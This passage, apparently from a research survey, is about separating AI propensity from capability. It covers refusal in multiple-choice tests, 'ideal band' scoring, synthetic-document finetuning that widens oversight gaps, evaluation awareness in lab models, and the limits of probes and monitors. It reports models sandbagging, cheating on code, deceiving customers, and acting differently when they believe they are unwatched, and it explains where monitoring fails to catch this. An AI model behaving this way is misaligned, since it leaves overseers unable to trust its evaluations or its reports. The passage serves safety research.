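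Epifantsev and colleagues argue that choosing a letter in a multiple-choice question competes with refusing. They tested this by switching off the ten attention heads in Llama that most promoted the answer letters. On questions that Llama usually refused when they were open-ended, the probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.64, and the probability of a word that typically opens a refusal, such as "I", rose from below 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off random heads in the same layers had little effect.

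This supports only weak competition between the two. Refusal gained only about a third of the probability that the correct letter lost, and a reply that opens with "I" isn't always a refusal. The effect was smaller still in Qwen. Of the parts of the prompt that the researchers varied, the instruction to reply with a letter suppressed refusal the most, wherever they placed it.

A multiple-choice score on hazardous topics therefore mostly measures competence, and it isn't evidence that the model would decline to help. The score may overstate what a user could get from the model, because recognising the right answer among four is easier than producing it. It may also understate what the model knows, because forcing the model to pick a letter prevents refusal but not sandbagging, as Nguyen's test on similar questions showed. Neither choosing an answer nor writing one predicts what the model would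 do with tools, because refusal in text is a poor guide to tool calls.

### A scale on which too much is as bad as too little

Capability tests have a well-developed statistical theory, borrowed from school examinations. In its usual form, the chance of success on a task is

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

where σ is the same function as in the formula for probes, θ is the ability of the person or model, b the difficulty of the task, and a how sharply success depends on the gap between them. More ability never lowers the chance of success.

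Romero-Alvarado and colleagues point out that propensities don't work this way. An agent that is too cautious leaves useful work undone, and one that is too bold makes reckless choices. They therefore give each task an "ideal band" with a lower limit l and an upper limit u:

P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the model's position on a propensity scale. The first σ falls towards zero when the model has too little of the propensity, and the second when it has too much. The factor A raises the peak to 1, and a is larger for narrow bands, which keeps the chance of success near one half at each limit. If the upper limit u goes to infinity, the second σ becomes 1 and the formula reduces to the one for capability, so the same theory covers both capability and propensity.

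One of their examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these pay $10, $15 and $5, so the second is best. On a scale of risk aversion, the band runs from −3 to 1. With their standard settings (a ≈ 1.65 and A ≈ 1.08 for a band this wide), the formula gives

| Risk aversion θ | Chance of choosing well |
|---|---|
| −3 | 54% |
| −1 | 100% |
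| 1 | 54% |
| 3 | 4% |

A model at 3 would take the certain $10 almost every time, so its failure doesn't show whether it can multiply 30 by one half.

To measure θ, the researchers wrote about 250 easy questions for each of four propensities, so that lack of skill would rarely cause an error. GPT-4.1 used written rubrics to set the limits of each band. "Ultracrepidarianism", the tendency to answer questions beyond one's knowledge, is the closest of the four to an agent's readiness to act. Across twelve models, the estimated θ usually rose or fell as the system prompts directed. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* has since extended the method to more propensities.

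Romero-Alvarado and colleagues then tested whether propensity helps predict which questions a model will get right. They trained classifiers on ratings of the capabilities each question requires, then added ratings of the propensities it calls for. On 360 reading questions, half of them unanswerable, this raised the average AUROC from 0.67–0.69 to about 0.69–0.70.

The experiments also included six existing benchmarks not designed around propensities. Adding propensity raised the AUROC by 0.019 when the classifier predicted results on a benchmark it had not seen, and 10 of the 12 models showed gains. When the classifier had trained on questions from the same benchmarks, the gain was 0.0015, which is indistinguishable from zero.

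Capability and propensity together predict success slightly better than capability alone. The gain may be small because propensity has little effect on how a model answers exam questions. The researchers expect a larger effect in long tasks with tools, but they have not tested this. Better prediction also doesn't show that the two are separate inside the model, since the classifiers use descriptions of the questions rather than the model's activations.

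### Changing what a model believes about the test

A measured propensity is only useful if it holds outside the test. A model that behaves well because its input suggests that it is being watched would have one value of θ in the test and another in use. Telling the model that nobody is watching may not help, because it may treat the claim as part of the test.

*Propensities Please* tries to make such claims believable through synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on invented documents written as though some fact were true. The researchers used this method to support short notices in the prompt, such as one saying that an outage had disabled monitoring. They compared how often the model misbehaved with and without the notice, and called the difference the oversight gap. Training widened the gap by 24 to 68 percentage points across tests of dishonesty, data manipulation, cheating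 on code and sandbagging.

The sandbagging test gave Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, a set of data-analysis tasks with and without a note. The note said that the developers were using the tasks to measure dangerous capabilities, and that a high score would count as a sign that the model could sabotage research. The training documents taught the model that the test had real consequences, since a model has a reason to sandbag only if it thinks its score matters. With the note, sandbagging rose from 43% before training to 96% afterwards. Without it, the model never sandbagged, before or after training.

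The change in belief greatly changed propensity, but the inclination was artificial because a system prompt had told Kimi to pursue a hidden goal whenever it could do so safely. The researchers had first looked for models that would do this unprompted, but none of the 13 open-weight models they examined did so reliably. Their results therefore show that the method can expose a planted inclination.

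The method could also create the inclination that it is meant to reveal. The researchers classified each run by whether the model's reasoning accepted the claim in the prompt, which makes it possible to separate a change in belief from a change in what the model does once it believes. These figures come from their counts:

| Test | Runs that accept the claim | Misbehaviour in those runs |
|---|---|---|
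| Kimi K2.6, sandbagging | 42% → 96% | 95% → 99% |
| Kimi K2.6, honesty with a customer | 12% → 90% | 92% → 99% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, cheating on code | 48% → 84% | 33% → 67% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, honesty with a customer | 48% → 67% | 19% → 49% |

Kimi nearly always misbehaved once it accepted the claim, both before and after training, so a change in belief explains almost all of the effect. In the other two models, runs that accepted the claim also became more likely to misbehave after training. If only the share of runs that accepted the claim had changed in GPT-OSS, its misbehaviour rate would have risen from 9% to about 13%, but it reached 33%. Either training also made the models more inclined to misbehave, or the models believed the claim only weakly when they accepted it before training.

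The GPT-OSS model is the more realistic case, because its inclination came from earlier training to seek rewards rather than from a prompt. In the researchers' controls, the same procedure had no effect on the ordinary GPT-OSS-120B, and documents on an unrelated subject did not significantly raise misbehaviour. They conclude that a change in propensity accounts for at most a minority of the effect. But in another test, Kimi's cheating on code rose from 3% to 32% even when the prompt said that monitoring was active.

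Training on the documents often damaged the models' reasoning in these tests while leaving their scores on standard capability benchmarks largely intact. The researchers added a further training step to limit the damage. A tester who checked competence only on those benchmarks would have missed the damage and might have attributed the resulting behaviour to propensity.

*Propensities Please* treats the oversight gap as a lower bound. A wider gap is evidence of a hidden inclination, but an unchanged gap might only mean that the model did not believe the documents.

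### What the laboratories find inside their own models

Developers have started to search their models' activations for signs that a model believes it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts from an automated audit of the model's behaviour, and a judge then scored each transcript for signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test. The judge connected this to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5.

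Evaluation awareness is also common in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The evaluator Apollo Research found it in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort, according to the news outlet Forkast. The two percentages come from different tests, so they don't show which company's model is more aware.

Neither figure measures how the models would have behaved without the awareness, a gap that cheema criticises in Anthropic's report. A judge may connect a belief to a choice that the model would have made anyway. Finding out requires an intervention, which Anthropic carried out on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to akulakov's summary in *Claude Mythos Preview Hides Its Reasoning*, the model's activations showed signs of unspoken test awareness in roughly 29% of the sessions. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed these representations, the model cooperated with misuse and deceived somewhat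 more often.

That result suggests that ordinary tests make the model look slightly safer than it is. But suppressing any active representation may disturb a model, so the size of the change is hard to judge without suppressing an irrelevant representation for comparison. Anthropic reports that the internal representations of a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5, appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use, but that the effects on behaviour have so far been modest.

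A small outside experiment found a larger effect in a newer model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a coding environment designed to tempt models into cheating and added one line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% to 7% of runs, while Fable 5.1's barely changed (57% to 53%). The line contains no technical information, so it almost certainly changed the model's propensity to cheat, not its ability. It may have worked by telling the model it was being tested, or by reminding it that its conduct mattered. The author calls the work very tentative, and the figures come from one environment.

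The developers' reports on sandbagging mostly describe what their models can do when asked. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that, in adversarial tests, the model could underperform on evaluations without the company's monitors detecting it. OpenAI had instructed the model to avoid detection, so this is evidence that it can sandbag but little evidence of whether it is inclined to. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that the company's monitoring found no sandbagging. It also describes the model as among the most capable Anthropic has tested at controlling its written reasoning, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

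A clean monitoring result is stronger evidence that a model doesn't sandbag when the monitoring is better at catching sandbagging. Suppose a developer puts the chance that a model sandbags at 10%, and its monitoring never raises a false alarm. If the monitoring would catch sandbagging 90% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1%. If it would catch it only 20% of the time, the chance is still about 8%. So as a model gets better at avoiding detection, a clean result becomes weaker evidence that it lacks the propensity, even if its behaviour stays the same. A few days after publishing its report, OpenAI added a caution that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that the company's published tests cannot rule out a model faking good behaviour.

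### What a monitor can watch

Entanglement between competence and propensity causes fewer problems for monitoring than for steering, because a monitor doesn't have to change the model. When Gupta and colleagues steered five models towards refusal, three of them lost most of their tool calls on benign requests. Measuring activations along the steering direction would not have removed any calls, and those measurements helped to predict unsafe ones.

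Entanglement can still cause monitoring errors. If a probe for inclination also responds to difficulty, it may flag hard but harmless tasks and miss harmful ones that are easy for the model. The developer can look for this by checking the probe separately on easy and hard tasks, and on successful and failed attempts.

Rare misbehaviour is difficult to monitor even with a good probe. Suppose that one tool call in 1,000 is harmful, and a probe catches 90% of harmful calls while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 calls, it would flag 90 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones, so only about one flagged call in twelve would be harmful. A probe this accurate can be used to select calls for a person or a second system to review, but blocking every flagged call would mostly obstruct legitimate work.

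Monitors can also read the model's written reasoning or look only at its actions. Forkast reports that GPT-6 Astra is easier to monitor from its actions alone than its predecessor, although its reasoning is less informative. OpenAI now runs a monitor for misaligned behaviour whenever customers use the model with tools.

Monitoring an agent's actions works whether or not competence and propensity separate, because a forbidden transfer of money looks the same in the log either way. Monitoring is less useful against sandbagging, because the agent's actions may look like those of a weaker agent doing its best, as Cedar's answers did. When sandbagging is the concern, a developer learns more by training a copy of the model on a correct solution and measuring how much its score rises.
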